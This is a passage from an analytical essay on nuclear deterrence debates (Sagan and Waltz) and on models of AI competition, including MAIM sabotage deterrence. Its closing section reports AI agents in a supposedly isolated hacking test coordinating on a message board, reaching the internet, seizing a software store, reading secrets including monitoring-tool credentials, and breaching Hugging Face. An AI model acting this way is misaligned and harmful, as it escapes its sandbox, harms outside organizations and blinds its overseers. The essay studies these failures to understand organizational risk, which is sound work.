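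Survivorship is a further problem, because a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to do this calculation. Anyone who can do it will therefore find that no such war has happened. If every nuclear war killed everyone, a peaceful record would be no evidence of low risk. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, though perhaps few of them would study deterrence theory. If there were a one in ten chance that anyone would do this calculation after a war, correcting for survivorship would raise the upper limit from 3.8% to about 6.6%. Philosophers disagree about whether such a correction is legitimate.

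An earlier RAND paper found that the United States appeared to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) recommends forecasting, in which people estimate the probability of specified events, to understand how a conventional war with China, Russia or North Korea might escalate. Forecasters can check their record on alerts and border clashes, which are much more common than nuclear wars, but people who predict those well may be no better at predicting nuclear war.

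## Comparing nuclear states: the debate between Sagan and Waltz

Most of the evidence about accidents and false alarms comes from the United States and the Soviet Union. The spread of nuclear weapons to other countries provides another test, because the two theories make different predictions about new nuclear states. If the weapons themselves make governments cautious, a poor dictatorship with ten bombs should behave much like a superpower. But if the danger depends on the organizations that hold the weapons, a state with a politically powerful army should be more dangerous than one with firm civilian control.

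Kenneth Waltz made the first prediction in 1981. Scott Sagan made the second in a 1994 article, which became his half of a book that he and Waltz published in 1995 and later revised.

### Waltz's case for small arsenals

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that leaders don't need to be clever or kind to be deterred, only "sensitive to costs". He gave the example of Idi Amin of Uganda, who slaughtered his own people but stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come. Waltz also argued that rulers want a country to rule. More than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities, and he could not imagine a government risking a loss on that scale.

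Waltz also thought a small arsenal was enough. An attacker would have to know how many warheads the victim had, where each one was, and that none would move or fire before it was hit. A minor power could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and leave its enemies to guess which were real. Even if an attack had an independent 90% chance of destroying each of ten warheads, at least one would survive about 65% of the time. When retaliation would be catastrophic, the deterrence condition requires only about a 1% chance of it.

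Waltz's historical example is the proposed air strike on Cuba, for which the Air Force would guarantee only 90% success. But Allison traced that estimate to a mistaken label in a manual, so some of the caution that Waltz attributes to the missiles came from an organization's error.

In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan objects that Waltz confuses what rational states should do with what real ones will do. A state may have a strong interest in avoiding nuclear war while its military follows old routines and protects its own budget. Sagan examines three operational requirements of deterrence: neither state may start a preventive war while its rival is still arming, both must build forces that can survive an attack, and neither may have weapons prone to accidental or unauthorized use. Waltz's 1981 list included the last two. Instead of the first, it required that a force's survival not depend on firing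 early in response to what might be a false alarm.

### Preventive war while a rival is arming

In a preventive war, a state attacks a weaker rival before the rival can grow strong. Sagan expects military officers to favor this more than civilians do. Officers tend to expect a long-term conflict to end in war, they prefer an offensive that follows their own plan, and they consider the postwar world the politicians' job.

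American officers did press for preventive nuclear war. In 1950 President Truman fired the commandant of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, for advocating it to the press. A few years later the college proposed threatening the Soviet Union with massive bombing unless it withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe. In November 1954 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee victory only before the Soviets achieved "atomic plenty". President Eisenhower had asked a group of officers that June what they would do with such a victory, which would leave the region from the Elbe to Vladivostok starving and without a government.

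The same disagreement arose over China. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs wanted to consider using nuclear weapons to attack its nuclear sites, and in 1969 the Soviet military prepared for a similar strike, but political leaders stopped both.

Waltz thinks soldiers may be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like. He also doubts that preventive strikes work. Unless the first strike is devastating, the attacker must strike again or occupy the country, and it risks losing a city once the victim might have a bomb. He thinks Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor only made Arab states more determined to build nuclear weapons.

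Sagan has better evidence than Waltz about what officers wanted, but he admits that it does not show the United States nearly started a preventive war. His argument is about states where nobody can overrule the officers. His best example is Pakistan, whose military-led government attacked India in 1965 before an expected Indian build-up was complete. Neither country had nuclear weapons then, so we can't tell whether a few Indian bombs would have stopped the attack.

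Civilians can also choose preventive attacks. Kennedy's and Johnson's officials asked Moscow to join or tolerate a strike on China. Elected leaders ordered Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had a bomb, which is consistent with Waltz's argument that nuclear weapons deter attack.

### Survivable forces

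Missile submarines became the safest part of the American arsenal, but Sagan describes how the Navy's leaders resisted them because they feared losing money for traditional programs. The submarines' supporters had to seek help from a committee of civilian outsiders. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the Air Force's priorities, behind four aircraft and a cruise missile. Both services wanted more weapons, but of other kinds.

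Routines can also make a seemingly secure force vulnerable. In the early 1970s the US Navy searched for an underwater cable that served a Soviet submarine base on the Pacific. The crew found it easily because the Soviets had put up a sign telling fishermen not to anchor there. Many of the cable's messages were unencrypted, and they allowed American submarines to follow Soviet ones on patrol. In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, but its planes patrolled at dawn, when an attack seemed most likely, and landed at 7:30. Israel attacked at 7:45, while the pilots were having breakfast, and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force.

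China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no dependable second-strike capability until the early 1980s. Sagan blames technical problems, political turmoil, and officers who kept asking for more missiles without trying to hide the ones they had. In 1975, Mao Zedong had to approve better concealment himself.

Waltz answers that no state wants "delicate" forces and that nuclear weapons are small and easy to move. He argues that if terrorists could hide a bomb, as everybody believes, a government could too. Sagan's cases undermine this argument. In the early 1990s, for example, North Korea tried to conceal nuclear waste at a site that copied a familiar Soviet layout, and American analysts recognized it at once.

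But a force can be much weaker than its owner thinks and still deter. In the earlier example, suppose one shared routine reveals where the whole arsenal is, so the ten warheads either all survive or are all destroyed. The chance that any survive then falls from 65% to 10%, a serious loss but still well above 1%. China was vulnerable for more than 15 years, and nobody attacked it. Egypt's planes carried conventional bombs, so Israel could tolerate missing a few. Sagan shows that militaries often build poor second-strike forces, but Waltz is probably right that even a fairly poor one discourages most attackers.

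### Accidents and unauthorized use

Sagan's American cases already gave reason to doubt that strong incentives prevent accidents. In *More Will Be Worse* he gives five reasons to expect more trouble in new nuclear states.

- **Crude weapons.** United Nations inspectors found an Iraqi bomb design so unstable that one of them worried about it falling off a desk.
- **Secrecy.** A hidden program escapes outside scrutiny, and engineers who cannot test a weapon find it harder to make it safe.
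- **Short distances.** The superpowers had hours to check a warning in the bomber era and less than ten minutes only from the 1970s. Neighbors such as India and Pakistan have very little time from the start.
- **Predelegation.** In the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorized officers to fire chemical and biological missiles at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. Losing contact with the capital could count as evidence.
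- **Unrest.** In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, a Chinese marshal fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometers across the country, partly to protect the weapons program from radicals.

The Iraqi example is especially worrying. On 28 January 1991, American planes hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing an explosion so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington about it. An Iraqi officer with worse information might have mistaken it for a nuclear attack, though no Iraqi officer fired the special warheads.

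Waltz says new nuclear states "have every incentive" to take good care of their weapons, but the officers at Malmstrom who improvised a way to launch their missiles in 1962 had the same incentive. His better argument is that a small arsenal is easier to control, and Sagan partly agrees. At the end of his chapter, Sagan recommends that the United States and Russia imitate some of the new nuclear states by keeping very few weapons, disassembled, stored away from their missiles and under civilian control. Sagan's prediction of more accidents therefore applies mainly to states that assemble their weapons and put them on alert.

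### Blunders without a nuclear war

Waltz's strongest point is that organizations have often blundered without causing a nuclear war. He finds it odd that "a happy nuclear past leads many to expect an unhappy nuclear future." The more near-accidents Sagan discovers, the stronger this argument seems, because a long list of harmless incidents is evidence that the average incident is not very dangerous. If there had been 20 serious incidents, each with a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war throughout would be only 12%. At 1% each, it would be 82%.

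In *Nuclear Deterrence and the 1990 Indo-Pakistani Crisis*, Fetter (1996) compares this reasoning to NASA's before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded. Managers knew that seals in the boosters had partly failed on earlier flights, and took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the damage was tolerable. The shuttle had flown successfully 24 times, but it would have had about a 38% chance of doing so even with a failure rate of one in 25.

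Fetter's more important point is that the risk of nuclear war has to be very low for nuclear weapons to save lives on balance. Suppose that they reduce the chance of a conventional war between two rivals from 20% to 5% a decade, and that such a war would kill 10,000 people. On average, this saves 1,500 lives a decade. If a nuclear war would kill ten million, an added risk of 0.015% a decade, or about one in 6,700, cancels that benefit. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how strong Waltz's evidence needs to be. A peaceful record can make a 10% risk look unlikely, but it comes nowhere near ruling out a risk of one in 6,700.

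Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This is a reasonable description of the stakes, but it isn't evidence of how likely Sagan is to be right, and it leaves out the conventional wars that Waltz thinks nuclear weapons prevent.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz calls the two countries an "object lesson" in nuclear peace and claims that states with nuclear weapons "have never fought one another". In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan answers that India and Pakistan fought in 1999, after Pakistani soldiers slipped into Indian-controlled Kashmir near Kargil. More than 1,000 soldiers died, which meets the usual threshold for a war in statistical studies. Sagan argues that Pakistan's generals attacked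 because they had the bomb and expected it to shield them from a serious response.

Waltz acknowledged that the two countries "continued for a time to spill blood" over Kashmir, so he may have meant only large wars, but that would make his claim much weaker. Kargil also suggests that believing his theory can be dangerous. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* points out that a government sure that its opponent will back down has little reason to hold back. Pakistan's generals seem to have reasoned roughly like this. India fought back, though it kept its forces on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir, and Pakistan withdrew. Sagan explains the start of this war better than Waltz does, though its limits fit Waltz's theory.

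On 9 March 2022 India fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. The missile, which Pakistan described as unarmed, crashed near the town of Mian Channu and killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the Indian Air Force said a court of inquiry had found that three officers departed from standard operating procedures, and the government dismissed them. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it asked for a joint investigation and later rejected the Indian findings as inadequate.

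Waltz had predicted that governments would be careful not to let a weapon strike another country by accident. India had good reason to be careful, but the accident still happened. The dismissal of the three officers fits Sagan's expectation that leaders will blame a system's operators rather than its design, although the officers may have been at fault. Pakistan's restraint supports Waltz, but the accident happened at a fairly quiet time. In a crisis, the same missile would have looked much more like the start of an attack.

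India and Pakistan exchanged air, missile and drone strikes for four days in May 2025, which is further evidence that nuclear weapons do not prevent limited fighting. Outsiders can learn much less from the conflict about how either side controlled its warheads.

### What nine nuclear states can show

By Waltz's count in *Waltz Responds*, the number of nuclear states peaked at ten, fell to seven and then rose to nine, which is a very small sample. None of the nine has had an accidental nuclear detonation. If we treat each state as one independent trial, this record is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as about 28% that a given state would have had one by now. Testing Sagan's prediction also requires splitting the nine into states with stronger and weaker civilian control, which leaves only a few in each group and no nuclear wars in either.

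Nuclear states are also hard to compare with non-nuclear states. Waltz thinks most countries never built the bomb because they felt secure without it. Those that built it presumably had more dangerous enemies, so frequent crises among them may be a reason they built it rather than a result of having it. Secrecy also distorts the comparison, because the United States has released far more about its mistakes than Pakistan or North Korea has.

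Sagan again treats the United States as a hard case for his theory, and expects the problems he finds there to be worse in states where civilians have less control over the military. This argument is persuasive for preventive war, since civilian control stopped the American generals from starting one. It is less persuasive for accidents, because the United States had a large arsenal on high alert, which made accidents more likely.

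Some of Waltz's claims are sweeping enough to check even with so few cases. He wrote that every new nuclear nation "has behaved exactly like all of the old ones" and that countries with nuclear weapons do not launch major conventional attacks on others. Kargil is hard to reconcile with the first claim. The second can't be right as written, because the same essay notes that the United States invaded six weak countries in twenty years. Sagan's point about telltale routines is better supported, since such routines revealed secrets in countries as different as the Soviet Union, Egypt and North Korea.

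### The case restated in 2022

In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Narang and Sagan (2022) accept that nuclear weapons have made their owners more cautious but argue that the conditions for this caution are eroding. Newer arsenals are smaller and easier to find, and several rivals now have to watch one another at the same time. They write that India's 2019 air strike on Pakistan was the first by one nuclear state on another's undisputed territory. They attribute the lack of escalation so far "largely" to luck, but that explanation is as hard to demonstrate as Waltz's belief that deterrence was responsible.

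Their argument is broader than Sagan's original one. In the 1990s he distinguished his theory from the view that some leaders lack the intelligence or emotional stability that deterrence requires. The new book includes a chapter by Rose McDermott on dictators who may act out of narcissism or a desire for revenge. Such leaders may well be dangerous, but a reckless decision by one of them is closer to a failure of rationality within Model I and is not evidence for a theory about organizations.

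Other chapters test the original theory more directly. Christopher Clary concludes that new nuclear forces will probably survive an attack, which supports Waltz, but that governments' fear of losing them will make crises worse. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller find that states tend to credit their own skill for escaping a crisis, and may therefore take greater risks in the next one. Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver expect many new nuclear states to keep tight central control in peacetime and hand authority to commanders during a crisis. If they are right, a peacetime inspection would make these arsenals look safer than they are, because central control would loosen just when false warnings became most believable.

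## Models of AI competition that treat companies and states as single players

Researchers who study AI competition often begin, as deterrence theorists did, by treating each player as a unitary rational actor. The player may be a research team, a company or a state, and the mathematics is much the same for all three.

### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

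A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so if e is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, even a weak team can win by taking more risks.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

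$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If µ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e).

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

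| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the model's teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and, in most situations, encouraging them to merge.

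In the model, a merger removes a player, and the new team chooses a single s. In a real merger, the two groups might keep competing for money and computers inside one company, as we would expect from Model III. The model also assumes that a team gets the safety it chooses. Suppose instead that each team achieves only 90% of it, because people skip checks or tests miss faults. In the simplest case, every payoff shrinks by a tenth, so the teams make the same choices as before. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would still choose complete safety, but the risk of disaster would be 10% instead of zero. Like the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war, this risk depends on how well organizations do their work, and making the teams friendlier would not reduce it.

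Newer models still treat each company or state as a single player. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each company chooses "Safe" or "Unsafe" in every round. An unsafe round moves it forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but raises its chance of losing everything at the end. A RAND model of the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, assumes that the outcome depends on a strategic choice about whether to accelerate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines whether self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. It lists among its limitations that policy comes from "a large number of agents within each nation" and that a ruling party is also trying to stay in power.

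### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, applies nuclear reasoning to AI. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data center. Because every state would expect this, none would risk trying for a monopoly. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

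*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, emphasizes that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it relies on sabotaging a rival's project before it is finished, not on retaliating after an attack. A government therefore has to act on a warning, as in a launch of missiles on warning, though it would probably have more than a few minutes to decide.

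The United States and China would each have to deter the other and restrain itself. The table sets out what this requires of a government.

| | To deter its rival | To restrain itself |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | How close the rival is to superintelligence, and which data centers merely run consumer products | What its own companies are building and how capable it is |
| Decide | Where the red line is, whether the rival has crossed it, and how severe the response should be | Whether to stop short of the line, accept inspections, and back down after sabotage |
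| Carry out | Sabotage in a planned order, stopping if the rival gives way | Make its companies comply, and leave their data centers vulnerable |

### Observing rivals and domestic companies

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. One is a red line that the other side can monitor. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. Abecassis objects that companies are approaching this point gradually, that developers cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and that a model can gain abilities after its training ends. A foreign government would have to learn all this through spies.

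Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it needs the inspections to detect.

Jason Ross Arnold adds in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that at least a dozen American labs are working on the most advanced models. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. Or they might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, which it had developed for considerably less money than comparable American models.

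Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that the Chinese government did not know much about DeepSeek's innovations either. He has spent 35 years in the technology business, much of it in China. If he is right, an American analyst using Model I would have been wrong to treat R1 as a move by Beijing, and Beijing could not have promised to hold back a project it barely knew about.

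Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice. They think vague red lines can deter, and point out that nobody has tested exactly which cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. They also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but MAIM makes a false alarm more dangerous because it could lead to an attack. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability will depend on what decision-makers believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Officials with different beliefs may read the same intelligence, so it also matters whose opinion prevails.

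### Deciding and acting as one body

The best-known criticism of MAIM's proposals is RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published soon after they appeared. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarizes its argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

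Other critics doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and that military cyber units prepare such attacks as part of their job. This is a good Model II argument, but it also implies that these agencies and units may go further than their leaders intend, as American planners did with launch on warning.

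*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, raised the problem of identifying the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage will deter a state no matter who carries it out. But they also want the early, milder attacks to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, and for that the rival must know who attacked. A company whose training run fails might blame a software bug, criminals or the wrong country. Even if it blames the right country, an agency there may have gone further than the country's leaders intended, as Soviet officers did when they shot down the U-2 over Cuba.

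Divisions inside the target country would also make sabotage less effective. Abecassis notes that different organizations run different kinds of AI hardware, so a single cyberattack would probably miss much of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, likely affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is still useful, partly because the target must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

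Abecassis also thinks governments may let private companies press ahead for fear that interfering would lose the race. Foreign analysts could then infer a national decision to pursue superintelligence when officials had only failed to agree on stopping it.

### If 50 teams have to comply

Restraint is harder to deliver than to promise. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agreement requires 50 teams in one country to stop a certain kind of training, and each complies with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is

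$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

A completely sincere government would therefore break the agreement about two times in five. For a 99% chance of full compliance, each team could fail only about one time in 5,000. A rival that discovered one violation and saw the country as a unitary rational actor would conclude that the government had cheated.

Independence makes backup safeguards effective, but it works against the government here because every team must comply. If a single office that was 99% reliable could switch off the computers of all 50 teams, the chance of full compliance would return to 99%, but one failure would release all 50. The illustration also treats every violation as equally serious, which is too pessimistic if most of the teams have too few chips to build anything dangerous.

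### Models that divide the player

Splitting one player into several can reverse a model's result. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a generalist company that builds an AI system and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. They share the revenue, and a regulator sets minimum levels of safety. If a single company did all the work, we would expect a minimum to raise the product's safety, leave it unchanged or make the company give up the product. But when the work is divided, a weak minimum can make the product less safe.

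Here is one way that could happen, again with invented numbers. Without a rule, the generalist brings a system up to 3 on some scale of safety, and the specialist adds 2, for a total of 5. The law then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 4. The generalist may now save money by stopping at 1, knowing that the specialist will have to add 3. The finished product then complies with the law at 4, but it is less safe than it would have been with no rule.

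*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) divides the company into an owner, who has formal authority, and an agent, such as an AI system, that controls production and may divert some of the company's capacity. The owner cannot reverse an allocation that the agent has already carried out. In a single-player model, a company would not divert capacity from its own goals. In this model, the owner's wishes are not enough to prevent diversion, and the result depends partly on how market prices affect the agent's incentives.

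Other models add players but still treat each one as a single actor. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models a regulator, a developer, a user and a "commentariat" that can investigate the developer's claims. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) covers users, developers and regulators, and explicitly treats each group as if it behaved like its average member. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. In their proposal, companies have their own commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts. This is more realistic than treating companies as instruments of the state, but it leaves out the internal disagreements that Allison would have looked for, such as one between a safety team and a sales department over a release date.

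### When a single-player model is good enough

A single-player model works well when differences inside the player would hardly change what it does. Fierce competition can make this true. In the race model, when µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. A company whose safety staff prevailed would lose the race, so the winner would behave the same way whoever ran it. The "as if" defense is therefore stronger for companies than it usually is for governments, because rivals can drive out a cautious company.

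Competition may not be that fierce, though. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that existing models focus largely on winner-takes-all races, although several advanced AI systems might coexist. When a company has more room to choose, its managers can also disagree about what to do. According to Graylin, managers at the Chinese company Alibaba are debating whether to keep giving its models away or protect its revenue, and an outsider cannot predict their decision just by assuming that Alibaba wants to succeed.

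Central control can also make the simplification reasonable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* openly treats the United States and China as unified actors. He thinks this is somewhat accurate for China and less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions, but he expects Washington to take more control if China begins sabotaging American projects. He puts the chance that MAIM will delay AI development by at least six months at about 25%. He gets this figure by multiplying a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it will then respond with effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Domestic politics enters this estimate only as a reason to adjust the last figure, because American militarists might prevail over those who want to negotiate.

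Graylin disagrees about China, whose AI companies he describes as competing with one another to survive. He accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. (He then models the two countries as two hunters deciding whether to cooperate, which shows how hard the single player is to avoid.)

Delaney and Graylin may both be right, but about different decisions. Beijing requires Chinese companies to get approval before they buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and Graylin cites an American official's remarks suggesting that none had been sold to China. A government that controls a single checkpoint can act almost as one player, but it has much less control over what thousands of researchers do with the chips they already own. Abecassis would move the red line back to chip production or to the concentration of chips in large data centers, where outsiders can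 see more and fewer organizations have to cooperate. If only three organizations had to comply, each with 99% reliability, all three would do so about 97% of the time.

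## Incident reports from AI companies

Most models of AI competition assume that a company does what its leaders choose. In 2026 several AI companies reported that their systems had broken into other organizations' computers during tests, though no leader had ordered the break-ins. The published accounts give enough detail to examine a company as Allison examined a government, by asking whether a routine failed, whether people inside the company disagreed, or whether the company weighed the risk and accepted it.

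### Accident theory before the accidents

Researchers began applying Perrow's ideas to AI about ten years earlier. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) measured the danger of weapons that would choose their own targets by how much harm a faulty one could do before a person corrected it. An operator who must approve each shot has a chance to stop the weapon, but one that fires until someone intervenes will go on doing harm while the operator notices the problem, understands it and acts.

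Scharre also worried that a software fault in one autonomous weapon may be present in every other weapon of its type, so that many of them could attack the wrong targets at once.

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas 2018) extended the argument to civilian AI. Many AI systems are opaque and act faster than a supervisor can follow, which gives them both properties Perrow thought dangerous. Maas shared Perrow's doubts about added safeguards, such as monitoring software and automatic shutoffs. He also expected companies to learn little from near-accidents, because people may not know what one looks like in an opaque system, and a team with a deadline has little reason to report a small anomaly. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich 2018) drew on high reliability theory to argue that where errors could be catastrophic, people and AI together must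 work as a high-reliability organization.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) objects that both theories cover only what happens after a military starts using a system. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery had failed to intercept it because the software's timing grew less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the system for long without restarting it.

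Ding concludes that this was not a "normal" accident, since people understood the cause, and that a better culture in the Army could not have prevented it. He blames software procurement in which contractors hear from users only when the design is almost finished. His evidence is three accidents and one success, the software used in the 2021 Kabul airlift, whose developers revised it repeatedly. Four cases cannot show how often early design decisions cause accidents. His point about culture is also debatable, because an army preoccupied with failure would presumably have told the contractor how it ran its missiles.

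More recent work examines AI companies themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, scored the published safety policies of 12 developers, and eight got 10% or less for risk culture. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, got 50%, partly for promising regular security training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors go beyond such documents and check whether a company's staff look for hidden faults before an incident exposes them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that many approaches to AI safety mistake better performance for greater safety and leave responsibility with front-line developers or customers.

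*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies high reliability theory to groups of AI agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Seven months later, a large group of agents turned out to be quite well organized, but for purposes other than safety.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

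| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | A shared software store had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They rebuilt the store and told its developer about the flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July |
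| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Responders began stopping the tests within six hours |
| 20 July | Stolen passwords and keys matched those that Hugging Face had lost | OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| 25 July | The investigation was under way | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

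The question to Hugging Face on 17 July shows how little OpenAI knew. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible either, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Both companies investigated the same attack for at least a day before anyone connected the two inquiries.

OpenAI had 46 days between the first sighting of the message board and the attack on Hugging Face, so events in that period were very loosely coupled. They moved much faster once the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Preventing the attack required someone to put together what an internal team saw in May, what the on-call staff saw in June and what the responders found in July, which did not have to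 be done at that speed.

The decision on 27 June is easier to defend than it looks, because the test asked models to hack and staff would have expected to see signs of hacking. NORAD had a similar problem in 1980, when its harmless line checks had the same format as an attack report. Maas's worry about unrecognizable near-accidents fits the June incident well.

Perrow's other condition, interactive complexity, fits better than tight coupling. OpenAI had installed the software store so that agents could get the programs they needed without contacting the public internet, but it became their main way onto the internet. Like the bomber that monitored Thule, this safeguard became a source of danger. It was also a source of common-mode failure, because many separate tests used the same store and login. On 19 July agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors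 of its security monitoring tool. Because these credentials were kept beside the systems the tool monitored, the tool was not very independent of them.

### A failed routine or an accepted risk

Model II explains the record from May to July fairly well. OpenAI says that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents. Following existing routines, responders treated the crash of the software store as a security problem, so they closed the weakness they had found and restarted work. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the message board. Like Egypt's air force in 1967, the company had prepared for the danger it expected, and it monitored models' reasoning more when staff used them for programming than in research tests.

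Even the shutdown took time to reach every part of the company. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work with the model's family was over, but on 29 July they found one more version still running.

A Model I analyst would answer that OpenAI had accepted the risk. A company competing to release powerful models needs to know whether they can hack, and a stricter environment would have slowed its research. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness given the threat as it then understood it, which is how a rational actor would explain a trade-off. The quick return to testing on 7 July also fits this interpretation.

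This is a reasonable explanation of how OpenAI designed the environment, but it explains what happened on 27 June less well. Letting one test continue was worth very little to the company, and there is no sign that anyone weighed this small gain against the possible harm to an outside company, as taking a calculated risk would require.

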